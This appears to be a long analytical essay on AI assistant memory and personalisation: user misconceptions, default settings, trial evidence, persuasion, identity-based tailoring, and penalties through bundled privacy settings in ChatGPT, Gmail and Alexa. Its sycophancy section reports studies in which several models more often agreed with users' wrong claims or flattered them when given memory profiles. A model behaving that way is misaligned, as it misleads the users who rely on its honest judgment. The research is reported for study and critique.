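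Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites users' messages. It might turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which asks for the same help without attributing the habit to the user. In a test on about 36 messages, the researchers judged that roughly nine in ten rewrites still led to an equally useful answer. The tool lets users get help without leaving a record, but it makes them responsible for protecting themselves from a feature they may never have chosen.

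### What users think memory is

A good consent screen is of limited use if people misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Some thought memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's general training data, where they might reach other users. Several, often those with technical experience, pictured software that summarises conversations and stores the important points separately, which is close to how saved memories work. Many said they didn't know, including one in AI research who had never used the feature.

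These mistakes can lead people to share too much or to refuse a feature they would have liked. Someone who believes that everything disappears when the chat window closes has no reason to look for a memory setting and may say more than they otherwise would, while someone who confuses memory with training may turn the feature down. The participants were all in their late teens or twenties and mostly university-educated, so the general public probably does not understand memory much better.

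Users misunderstood how chatbots handled their data even before chatbots had memory features. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews with users about how they thought chatbots used their input. *Beyond PII* (2025), which reviews this research, reports that users wrongly assumed chatbots worked like search engines. It also summarises *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a study of users in the UK. Few of them engaged with the privacy controls, and many misunderstood what deleting data or opting out of training would achieve. Experience doesn't necessarily clear this up, since some of the people Xu and colleagues surveyed had deleted something and still wondered whether it was "truly gone".

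Providers' descriptions have added to the confusion. OpenAI's help pages emphasised the user's requests to save details, but also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. Dash and colleagues found that unrequested entries were the norm. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of their 80 participants, but only 25 people had ever requested a memory update.

A user could easily fail to notice what ChatGPT infers and saves about them. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which examined histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that ChatGPT had also stored temporary symptoms as ongoing conditions. In the researchers' own tests, the "memory updated" notice did not always appear when ChatGPT saved something.

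OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked, but Dash and colleagues counted 54% of participants as having at least one memory in the GDPR's specially protected categories. The labelling was rough, but the true share is very unlikely to be near zero. Both audits cover ChatGPT's older memory system. The newer one updates memories in the background, which makes it harder to say when a notice should appear.

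### What it means when users leave memory on

The case for turning memory on by default is that it saves effort. If most users want it, only the rest need to visit the settings to opt out. This would be a good argument if everyone knew about the setting and could change it easily, because the best default would then be the more popular one.

Many people never change a default, so the harm of being stuck with the wrong one also matters. Let *p* be the share of users who want memory, *b* the loss to someone who wants it but goes without, and *h* the harm to someone who has it but doesn't want it. If both groups are equally likely to leave the default alone, "on" is the better default only when *p · b* > (1 − *p*) · *h*. If 70% of users want memory, "on" becomes the worse default once *h* is more than about 2.3 times *b*. Having to retype dietary needs is a small loss, but the harm could be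 enormous for a user whose partner opens the same account and finds a record of a pregnancy.

Users who start with the feature off are also probably less likely to stay with their default than users who start with it on. Google's pop-ups show that a provider will readily tell people about a useful feature they have not turned on, but it has much less reason to remind them about one that is already running. A default of "off" therefore gives the provider a motive to explain the feature, even if the explanation reads like advertising.

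The share of users who switch memory off is the share who object multiplied by the share of objectors who discover the setting, find it and use it. If 3% switch it off, it could be that 3% object and all of them act, or equally that 30% object and only one in ten acts. A low rate therefore doesn't establish that users agree, though providers might cite it as a sign that they do.

The evidence suggests that the share of users who opt out of training is often low. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that only 14% of participants who were shown a training opt-out had used one in emotional conversations with a chatbot. *Position* (2025) argues that providers' opt-outs from training are "deliberately complex and often ineffective". It lists three routes for ChatGPT: the settings, a separate privacy website and temporary chats. This complexity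 deters users, though it may well have built up by accident as companies added features.

In the data behind *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 766 of 1,057 users had memory entries, but this doesn't show how many of the other 291 had turned memory off. Some may have done so, while others may have left it on without ChatGPT saving anything about them.

Providers may also be reluctant to make these controls prominent. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, people who saw a training opt-out were substantially less willing to use the chatbot than people who saw a way to delete their data. Willingness was also low among those who saw a memory switch. Participants had trouble understanding the training opt-out, and some described it in terms of betrayal. A possible explanation is that people learn from an opt-out about a practice they had not suspected,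 while a delete button reassures them.

When asked directly, people give very different answers from what unchanged settings would suggest. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that Americans were generally unwilling to give a chatbot access to their personal data in exchange for personalisation, even when offered a premium subscription worth $200 a month. But respondents lose nothing by refusing in a survey, and people who object in principle may still enjoy an assistant that remembers their projects.

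A provider could easily get better evidence by showing a random sample of users what the memory feature has stored about them, offering two equally prominent buttons for keeping it on or turning it off, and publishing how many chose each. If nearly everyone kept it on, the provider would have a much stronger case for its default than it can make from the fact that users haven't objected.

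## What accepting personalisation does to users

Even if a provider showed users everything it had stored about them and made the accept and decline buttons equally prominent, users would still need to know how accepting was likely to affect them. Personalisation might improve the assistant's answers, and it might also influence what users believe, what they reveal and whom they ask for advice. Researchers have some evidence on both, though much of it comes from simulated users.

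### Five days of relationship advice

The best evidence on how personalisation affects people comes from a Google DeepMind trial that Akbulut and colleagues published in September 2026. Participants completed a long survey about their personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. Each day for five days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing a set topic, such as boundaries with someone in their life or a difficult conversation they needed to have.

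The control chatbot started afresh every day. The memory chatbot received a running summary of the participant's earlier sessions, which a model updated each night, and the survey chatbot received a summary of the participant's survey answers. 999 people completed the five sessions, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

Participants scored both personalised chatbots much higher for seeming to know them, with *d* = 0.67 for the chatbot that used memory and 0.79 for the one that used a survey profile. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) But participants did not rate the personalised chatbots as more useful, competent or appropriate, and did not feel closer to them. They also did not find them significantly creepier or regret sharing information more.

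Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose over the five days in every group, including the one whose chatbot remembered nothing. On a seven-step closeness scale, the memory group averaged 4.18 and the control group 4.16. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to +0.3 steps, so memory is very unlikely to have had a large effect on closeness in this trial, but it may have had a small one.

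The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance and corrected for testing several at once. They did not apply that correction to their exploratory analyses, two of which suggest that memory had some influence. One analysis used a task after the last session, in which participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and could open a box of suggestions from an assistant. The box contained ten sensible suggestions, such as resetting a router, and ten supposedly impossible ones, such as slicing bread. Participants expected ten cents for each valid use and two dollars more if the whole list was valid.

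In the registered test of over-reliance, memory users accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. They accepted about 0.5 more of the sensible suggestions on average (*d* = 0.17). Accepting sensible suggestions does no harm, but everyone saw the same list, so the effect, if real, means that talking to the memory chatbot made people more receptive to advice that wasn't tailored to them. The measure is also a little rough, because one of the "impossible" suggestions, replacing a compass needle with a paperclip, works if the paperclip is magnetised.

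The other analysis counted how often participants revealed feelings, opinions, experiences or facts about themselves. The counts rose in every group, but faster with memory (*d* = 0.08 per session). Memory users averaged 3.34 disclosures, compared with 3.04 in the control group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction. Memory users did not describe their conversations as more intimate. They may have revealed more without noticing, or found it natural to return to people they had already mentioned.

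Both effects are small and come from many tests. The robustness check alone covers 71 model terms across 16 outcomes, so a few would probably look significant by chance. Other exploratory results suggest the opposite. By the end, memory users were less likely than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable (*d* = −0.23).

After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice (*d* = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the survey profile). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. This could explain the survey group's reaction but not the memory group's, because the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The memory chatbot also had different instructions from the control chatbot, including a rule that very few of its replies should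 be generic. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain the first-day gap. It could also account for part of any later difference between the memory and control groups.

Only one difference between groups in the registered outcomes remained significant after correction. People who used the control or memory chatbot became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group stayed about as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. The difference between the survey and control groups was significant for experts (*d* = 0.29) and marginally significant for friends. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to use it in place of a person.

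These results cover one subject over five days, on topics the researchers chose. A commercial assistant's memory builds up over months and may draw on email or search history. The trial's chatbots used only what participants had stated, while commercial systems infer much more. Nobody in the trial chose personalisation or could refuse it, so the results may not apply to people who actively want it.

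Akbulut and colleagues also summarise an earlier trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in which access to past chats did not change how appealing people found a chatbot or affect their social and emotional health. It did make them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

### Whether the answers get better

People in the DeepMind trial did not rate the personalised chatbots as more useful, as might have been expected if personalisation made answers much better. Direct comparisons of answers with and without user information are also discouraging, at least for general descriptions of the user.

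In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues gave one of four models a written description of the user, much as commercial assistants do. Participants preferred this model's opening answer in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for a generic model. They would also have paid 22 cents a week less for it than for the generic model. They preferred the model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings in 28.5% of trials and the individually tuned model in 31.8%.

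Answer length explains much of this, because the model with the description wrote the shortest answers and each extra 100 characters raised the odds of a participant choosing an answer by 57%. The individually tuned model kept an advantage over the generic one after the researchers adjusted for length, so tailoring can improve answers. All four were fairly small open models, and a current assistant would probably make better use of the same description.

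*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of profile on 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese assistant. Each profile gave the user's age group, region, education, stage of life, type of device, how much they used AI and how often they complained. A judge model preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the judge could also see the profile, it still preferred that answer in 54.8%, so some of the tailoring did suit the user. But knowing that someone lives in a big city and owns an expensive phone probably doesn't help an assistant with a task like translating their email.

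Personal details can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, with retrieved memories, with both and with neither. Personalisation reduced accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, where the right answer is the same for everyone.

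The researchers also measured whether personalisation narrows the range of useful options a user sees. Let *A* be the set of options useful to a particular user and *C* the set the assistant recommends. The share of useful options the user sees is |*C* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|. If ten careers would suit someone and the assistant suggests four of them and one unsuitable career, the share is 0.4. The researchers found that profiles and memories made this narrowing worse. Users would struggle to notice it, because a short list that fits their tastes looks like good service.

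Other errors are just as hard to spot. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models repeating a user's earlier mistake instead of giving the correct fact. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that remembered attributes such as age, occupation or disability changed the reasoning four models gave on open-ended questions, even when the final answers looked plausible.

Developers can probably fix some of these problems. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant memories interfered with models' understanding of what users wanted. They built a method that selects which memories to use, and it resolved 80% of their bad cases from a large commercial assistant.

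Memory can still be well worth having. Most of these tests are designed to find harm, and Wang, Wu and colleagues deliberately excluded any memory that would help answer the question. A nut allergy would be such a memory when someone asks for a recipe. A fair estimate of the benefit would need a sample of ordinary requests, users' actual stored memories, and ratings from those users. It would also need to compare memory with what users would have typed anyway.

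### Whether the assistant agrees too much

Many researchers worry that personal information makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them when they should not. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 US students each sent about 90 everyday questions to the study's chatbot.

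The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers compared replies written with no context, with a student's past chats, and with a memory profile summarising those chats.

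| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with past chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the summary had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. It came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information in the summary. Some models also became more agreeable (by 15 points for Llama) after long conversations that contained nothing about the user.

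Two of the models also explained US policy on ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The match became closer only when a model could work out the student's politics from their chats.

For the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models. Because users are often right, they counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

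A profile of somebody else had little effect, so adding biographical text does not by itself explain the increase. The increase shrank to 2.42 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message. The researchers note that this is a stress test, because they designed each message to draw agreement from the person in the profile. Real memories are patchier and often irrelevant.

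Memory also makes a new kind of false agreement possible, in which the assistant goes along with a user's reference to something it has no memory of. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests for this behaviour, which could strengthen a user's false belief about their own past.

Users may encourage sycophancy by rewarding it. In PRISM-X, the fine-tuned models scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers of the same length, though they rewarded specific, concrete answers about twice as strongly. The increase in sycophancy was measured across the pooled and individually tuned models together, so it probably comes from training on people's approval in general. Personalisation could add to the problem if an assistant learns which kind of sycophancy works on a particular user.

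The evidence that memory can make a model more agreeable is fairly strong, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and its instructions. The small changes in GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that developers can mostly prevent this increase. Companies have since released newer models, so these figures are a poor guide to any assistant today. A provider could run the same tests on its own product, with its real memory system, and show users the results when it asks them to turn memory on.

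### Whether personal information makes an assistant more persuasive

Personal information might also help an assistant change a user's mind, and studies disagree about how much. Some of the largest reported effects come from advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues matched Facebook ads to people's level of extraversion or openness. Matched ads received up to 40% more clicks and led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

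Matz, Teeny and colleagues used messages written by ChatGPT in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, people found messages matched to their psychological profile significantly more persuasive, and the matching also affected outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate online against either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent agreed more with its side afterwards were about 81% higher than in debates between two humans. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

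*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of almost 77,000 people, found that personalisation added only about 0.4 points to a model's persuasive effect, measured on a 100-point scale of agreement with a political statement. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its rhetorical instructions increased it by up to 27%.

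Part of the disagreement comes from how the results are expressed. If ten people in 10,000 click on an ordinary ad and 14 click on a matched one, clicks rise by 40%, but the matching changes the behaviour of only four people. An increase in odds can also sound larger than the corresponding increase in probability. If 30% of people would have moved towards a human debater, odds 81% higher would mean that about 44% moved towards GPT-4. That is still a large difference, but the share rises by less than half.

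The studies also made different comparisons. For their headline figure, Salvi and colleagues compared a personalised GPT-4 with humans, so the figure includes any general advantage GPT-4 has as a debater. The personalised version was significantly more persuasive than humans and the ordinary version was not, but this doesn't establish that the two versions differed from each other. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised and unpersonalised AI directly, with a far larger sample, so their estimate is the better guide to how much personal information adds to an AI's persuasiveness in a political conversation.

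The result may not apply to shopping, where people often care less about the outcome and a small nudge can decide what they buy. Even an unpersonalised model can also learn someone's objections during a conversation and answer them, which leaves less for a profile to add than in a one-line advertisement.

The risk of political persuasion is probably a weak reason to keep memory off, because an assistant trained to persuade would be nearly as effective without the user's data. But none of these studies tested an assistant that could draw on months of intimate conversations, which might help it persuade more than knowing the user's age and party would.

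### Wanting some kinds of tailoring and not others

Personal information often reveals which groups someone belongs to, and users may want an assistant to consider this for some questions but not others. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 people in the United States in spring 2025 about 60 typical requests. Two-thirds wanted a personalised answer about what to make for dinner, but only 21% wanted one when asking for Python code.

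Black participants wanted answers tailored to their race for 16.7% of requests, compared with 11.1% for White participants. Women wanted answers tailored to their gender for 23.0% of requests, compared with 19.9% for men. The groups that wanted more tailoring, Black participants and women, also worried more about answers that were stereotyped and answers that were too generic. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black participants rated their worry about stereotyped answers at 6.4, compared with 3.6 for White participants, and their worry about generic answers at 6.2, compared with 4.8.

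Wang and colleagues call this a double bind. If a Black user turns personalisation on, the assistant may treat them as a typical member of a group. If they turn it off, they get the standard answer, which may suit somebody else better. Some users therefore face a worse choice than others. This problem would not show up in settings data, because all four groups in the survey were about equally willing to turn on each kind of personalisation.

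In a second study, 800 people put 13 standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and returned the answers. The assistants often gave different people the same answers. When asked to recommend cuisines, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian to four. Both assistants recommended different haircuts to men and women, which many users would want. Gemini also gave men and women different suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods, but it is much less clear that users wanted this.

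Otherwise, the researchers found little tailoring by race or gender. When they followed earlier simulations and added the user's race to the prompt, the model behind ChatGPT recommended the film *Black Panther* to every user described as Black. In real accounts, ChatGPT recommended it to one person in 400, although half of the account holders were Black. Invented profiles may also exaggerate other effects of personalisation, including the increase in agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found.

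Disclosing an identity to an assistant can change the advice it gives. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 replies from six models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. When the prompt disclosed that the user was autistic, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontation, new experiences and romantic relationships.

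The researchers discussed these patterns with 11 autistic people. Some found the cautious advice supportive, while others called it infantilising and worried that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs. Someone who mentions a diagnosis in one conversation can judge the resulting advice, but if the assistant stores the diagnosis, later advice may become more cautious without the user realising why.

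People may also change their minds about personalisation after seeing more of it. Early in Wang and colleagues' second study, after reviewing what ChatGPT had stored about them, 91% of participants said they would keep using memory. By the end, only 26% wanted to leave personalisation on. However, the study had no comparison group, and the researchers had asked everyone to turn personalisation on, so some participants may have just wanted their old settings back.

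Small payments can lead people to share more. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues' *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the same work, reports that participants were twice as likely to give the researchers their ChatGPT memories when offered an extra 40 cents.

### Control over the tool and influence over the user

People who disagree about whether personalisation helps or harms autonomy are often asking different questions. Some are asking whether users can decide what information the assistant has and how it behaves. Others are asking whether the assistant changes what users believe, want or do in ways they would reject if they understood them.

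Personalisation can increase users' control, as Kirk and colleagues argued in 2023, but whether it does depends on the method. PRISM-X participants rated asking users for their preferences as much more acceptable (74.2 out of 100) than inferring them (52.5). They also rated the use of chat history lower for autonomy than for usefulness.

In Wang and colleagues' study, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know that it kept a list of memories, so they could not control that list. Asking ChatGPT was also unreliable. Even when users had entered their name in its settings, 39% of its replies said that it did not have the name. Wang and colleagues also asked people to write rules for when a chatbot should personalise. The most common theme, from 22% of them, was not to personalise on work topics, but another 9% wanted personalisation only for work, and many wrote rules too vague to follow.

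Giving users more control over personalisation may not reduce its influence on them. A user could write every instruction, check every memory and still end up with an assistant that agrees with them too readily, perhaps because they asked it to be encouraging. Participants in the DeepMind trial had no say in how the chatbot used their information, yet personalisation made no detectable difference to them on most measures.

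Akbulut and colleagues usefully suggest judging disclosure by whether users would endorse what they shared if they thought about it later. The same standard could apply to opinions and decisions. It is harder to meet than a standard of control, because people must recognise an influence before they can endorse or reject it.

Declining personalisation doesn't protect people from influence. In the DeepMind trial, people whose chatbot remembered nothing still felt closer to it each day and became less comfortable asking other people for advice. A provider can let users decide whether it may use their information, but it should limit flattery and manipulation whatever they choose.

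## What declining costs, and when the cost is a penalty

Declining personalisation can cost a user the forgone gain, and the provider may add a penalty on top. To separate the two, suppose that a user scores an assistant's help out of 100 over a month of ordinary requests. Let *P* be the score for the personalised service, *G* the score for the generic service, and *D* the score for what a decliner actually receives. Then

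*P* − *D* = (*P* − *G*) + (*G* − *D*)

where *P* − *G* is the forgone gain and *G* − *D* is the penalty. If *P* = 82, *G* = 75 and *D* = 70, the decliner is 12 points worse off than someone who accepts, made up of a forgone gain of 7 and a penalty of 5. The user might lose the 7 points because the assistant no longer suggests recipes that suit their diet. They might lose the other 5 because the provider also removes file uploads, which work just as well without any record of what the user eats.

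The equation holds for any value of *G*, because *G* cancels out. The hard part is therefore choosing and estimating *G*. Outsiders can compare the personalised service with what decliners get, but the provider may never have built the best generic service it could offer.

A large gap doesn't imply a large penalty. If the provider improves the personalised service from 82 to 90, the gap grows to 20 points, but decliners are no worse off and the penalty is still 5. A small gap doesn't rule out a penalty either. In the UXBench Pro tests, a judge model mostly preferred answers written without a user profile, so the forgone gain can be negative. With *P* = 73, *G* = 75 and *D* = 70, the gap is only 3 points, but the penalty is still 5.

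The definition of *G* holds the provider's costs constant, so users who decline can't demand extra spending to make up for the missing data. It excludes only what the provider holds or infers about the user, so a generic assistant still reads the user's question.

### How decliners lose out

If a user doesn't connect Gmail, Gemini can't look up their flight. This is a missed benefit, not a penalty, however large the loss. The loss stays small if the provider lets the user type in the arrival time instead. A provider that refuses to plan the trip until the user connects an inbox adds a penalty.

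A provider might also give decliners fewer messages a day or a weaker model. The missing data doesn't require either change. A prompt without personal text is usually shorter, so it should cost slightly less to process. Lower limits are therefore a penalty under the definition, even if the provider has a business reason for them. ChatGPT's free plan has a similar trade-off, with lower limits for users who turn off ads.

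Users who decline can also lose out when a system draws conclusions from their missing data. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) describes a health insurer that asks every customer for base data, such as age and state of residence, and offers a fitness app that collects more. People who wear fitness trackers tend to exercise more, so a pricing model can treat a missing fitness score as a sign of poor health. In the paper's experiments, average predictions for people who withheld data could be almost 20% worse than their base data justified. The paper also proposes a way of training models to prevent this.

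A firm can draw conclusions about people who decline without seeing anyone's data. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes a car insurer, AnPac, that gave a discount to families whose teenage driver used a device that reported speeding and seat-belt use to the parents. AnPac received none of the readings. It gave the discount because agreeing to the device suggested a responsible family, so a careful family that refused for the sake of privacy paid more. An assistant's provider could similarly treat people who turn memory off as more likely to misuse the assistant and apply stricter checks to their requests, which users would have trouble detecting.

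Decliners can fall behind even if the provider takes nothing away. Suppose better models raise the generic service the provider could offer from 75 to 80, but the engineers work only on the personalised version and decliners stay at 70. The penalty has doubled, from 5 points to 10. Under the cost condition, *G* excludes improvements that would take a lot of separate work for a few decliners. But many improvements to a model would help everyone with little extra work, and withholding those is a penalty.

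Being asked again takes time and attention, even when the answers are as good as before. Only people who keep pressing "Not now" get Google's repeated pop-ups. One more tap is trivial, but a fair score for *D* should count the interruptions as well as the quality of the answers.

### Bundling in ChatGPT, Gmail and Alexa

Bundling is easier to document than most of these losses, because companies describe what each switch turns off. ChatGPT users gained a switch for chat history on 25 April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* explained that conversations started with history off would not be used to train its models or appear in the history sidebar. A user who objected only to training therefore also lost the list of past chats.

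These users were refusing training, so what they got should be compared with the best ChatGPT that OpenAI could have given them without training on their chats. That version would have included the sidebar, because OpenAI could save conversations for users to reread without training a model on them. Beebom, a technology site, pointed out that OpenAI already had a separate privacy portal where users could refuse training and keep their history, but did not promote it in ChatGPT's interface. Beebom described tying chat history to training in the main settings as "punitive".

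The combined switch suited people who wanted neither training nor a history, and OpenAI deleted their new chats after 30 days. It penalised people who wanted the history without the training, who waited about a year for a straightforward remedy. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* dates the separation of the two settings to late April 2024. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, users of personal plans can now keep their history and turn off "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default.

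Gemini's Keep activity setting creates a similar bundle today by controlling both training and the Gmail connection. Vonk (2026) found in *Which AI assistant?* that memory and Gems (versions of the assistant with fixed instructions) depend on it too. Memory needs some record of past chats, but a Gem runs on instructions the user wrote. None of these features needs Google to train on the user's conversations, so the bundle penalises users who want the features but object to the training.

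Gmail's case is more mixed. *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail* (Manoharan, November 2020) announced a single choice about whether Google could use a person's Gmail, Chat and Meet data for "smart" features. People who declined could still use Gmail, but without conveniences such as the tabbed inbox and suggested replies. Google now has three independent switches: one for features within Gmail, Chat and Meet, one for features across its Workspace office apps, and one for other products such as Maps and the Gemini app. Each still controls several features at once.

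Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, reports that turning off smart features in Gmail also removes spelling and grammar correction. Google's list doesn't mention this, but the list may be incomplete. The features differ in how much they depend on the user's data, and a rough classification might look like this:

| Feature lost | What it probably needs | Kind of loss |
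|---|---|---|
| Flight details from Gmail shown in Calendar | The user's emails | Forgone gain |
| Suggested text while writing | The draft, and perhaps the user's earlier writing | Some of each |
| Sorting into Primary, Social and Promotions | The incoming email, and perhaps the user's habits | Mostly penalty, if general rules sort nearly as well |
| Spelling and grammar correction | The sentence on the screen | Penalty |

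The penalty for losing spelling correction is small, because most browsers have their own spell checker. The bundle has grown since 2020. Brinkmann notes that Google added Gemini to the smart features in 2025, and that a user who wants to keep it out of their emails has to give up the older features too.

Google combined the choices to make them easier to understand, and a separate switch for every feature would be tiresome. But the company has shown that it can run some of these tools without learning from the people who use them. According to an older Google help page, people who had turned off smart features could still use conversation summaries and suggested replies in Chat, which had their own settings. Google did not use those people's data to improve the underlying models. The tools still had to read the messages, so they would not have satisfied someone who objected to any automated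 reading.

Amazon's change to Alexa is the hardest of these cases to classify. Some Echo owners could choose to have their voice commands processed on the device, without sending recordings to Amazon. Amazon ended this option on 28 March 2025. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon's email to customers said Alexa's new generative AI features rely on cloud processing. That is a good reason to withhold the new features from people who keep their recordings at home, and missing those features is a forgone gain. But the new features' reliance on the cloud doesn't explain why these people also had to lose on-device processing, which already handled their commands.

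Amazon could reply that too few people used the old option to justify its cost. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the option existed on only three Echo models, for US users with English settings, and Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used it. If supporting so few people costs far more per person, a generic service at the same cost wouldn't include local processing, so removing it wouldn't be a penalty. But the share of all customers who used the option is a poor measure of demand, because many customers owned a speaker without it and the rest had to find it and turn it on.

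BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* describes how Amazon moved people who took no action to a setting called "Don't save recordings", a sensible default for customers who had already asked for privacy. However, The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) reports that choosing this setting turns off personalisation features. Recognising who is speaking probably requires a stored voice sample, so part of this loss is a benefit that users forgo by declining. Whether the rest is a penalty depends on which features could work with less revealing data than recordings.

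### Why the baseline is disputed

Google turns Gmail's smart features off by default in Britain and on by default in the United States. A user in London who accepts them therefore appears to gain something, while a user in New York who refuses them appears to lose something. Both are choosing between the same two versions of Gmail, so it would be odd if refusing the features counted as a penalty only in New York.

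Philosophers have run into the same problem in distinguishing threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any ordinary offer has the structure of a threat, in that one person will do something if, and only if, the other does something. "Your money or your life" is robbery when it comes from a mugger, but a drug company could make the same proposal to a customer whose life its drug would save. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Applying these definitions requires a baseline against which to measure "worse" and "better".

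Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped the modern debate, described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. His best-known example shows that this can mean two things. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

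The stakes with an assistant are much lower, but the ambiguity is the same. Suppose a provider gave everyone a service worth 70 points last year. It now gives 82 to users who accept personalisation and leaves decliners at 70, although it could give them 75 at the same cost. Compared with last year, decliners have lost nothing, so the provider can present personalisation as purely an offer. Compared with the generic service it could give them, they are 5 points short. Compared with having no assistant, even 70 points is a benefit, and a provider that charges nothing may say it doesn't owe anyone more.

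We can't use the user's preference to decide which comparison is right, because most users who decline would like all 82 points without sharing anything, just as many workers would like to be paid for doing nothing. Alan Wertheimer instead used a moral baseline in a 1987 book that the Stanford entry treats as the current standard. He considered a proposal coercive if it would leave the person both worse off than they ought to be, often because it violates their rights, and with no reasonable choice but to give in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also accepted that several baselines can be useful, depending on what is at issue.

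Under Wertheimer's test, the penalties in the bundling cases are probably not coercive. ChatGPT users probably had no right to a history sidebar, and most could reasonably have managed without one. But a decision can be less than fully free without being coerced. Kiener notes that the same pressure may count as coercion for one purpose and not for another, so a threat can be a wrongful interference but too minor to invalidate the victim's consent.

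Changes to an existing service are also hard to classify as penalties or not. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the example of a merchant who raises prices. Customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making a poorer offer, not threatening anyone. Amazon could describe its change to Alexa in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the merchant's customers can keep their money, whereas the Echo's owners had already paid for a speaker that offered local processing.

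David Zimmerman argued that even an offer can be coercive if the person making it is also blocking something better. In one example, an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. By this standard, a small penalty for declining is more troubling when the provider also makes it hard to switch to a competitor. The import and export tools that assistants now offer reduce this concern but don't remove it.

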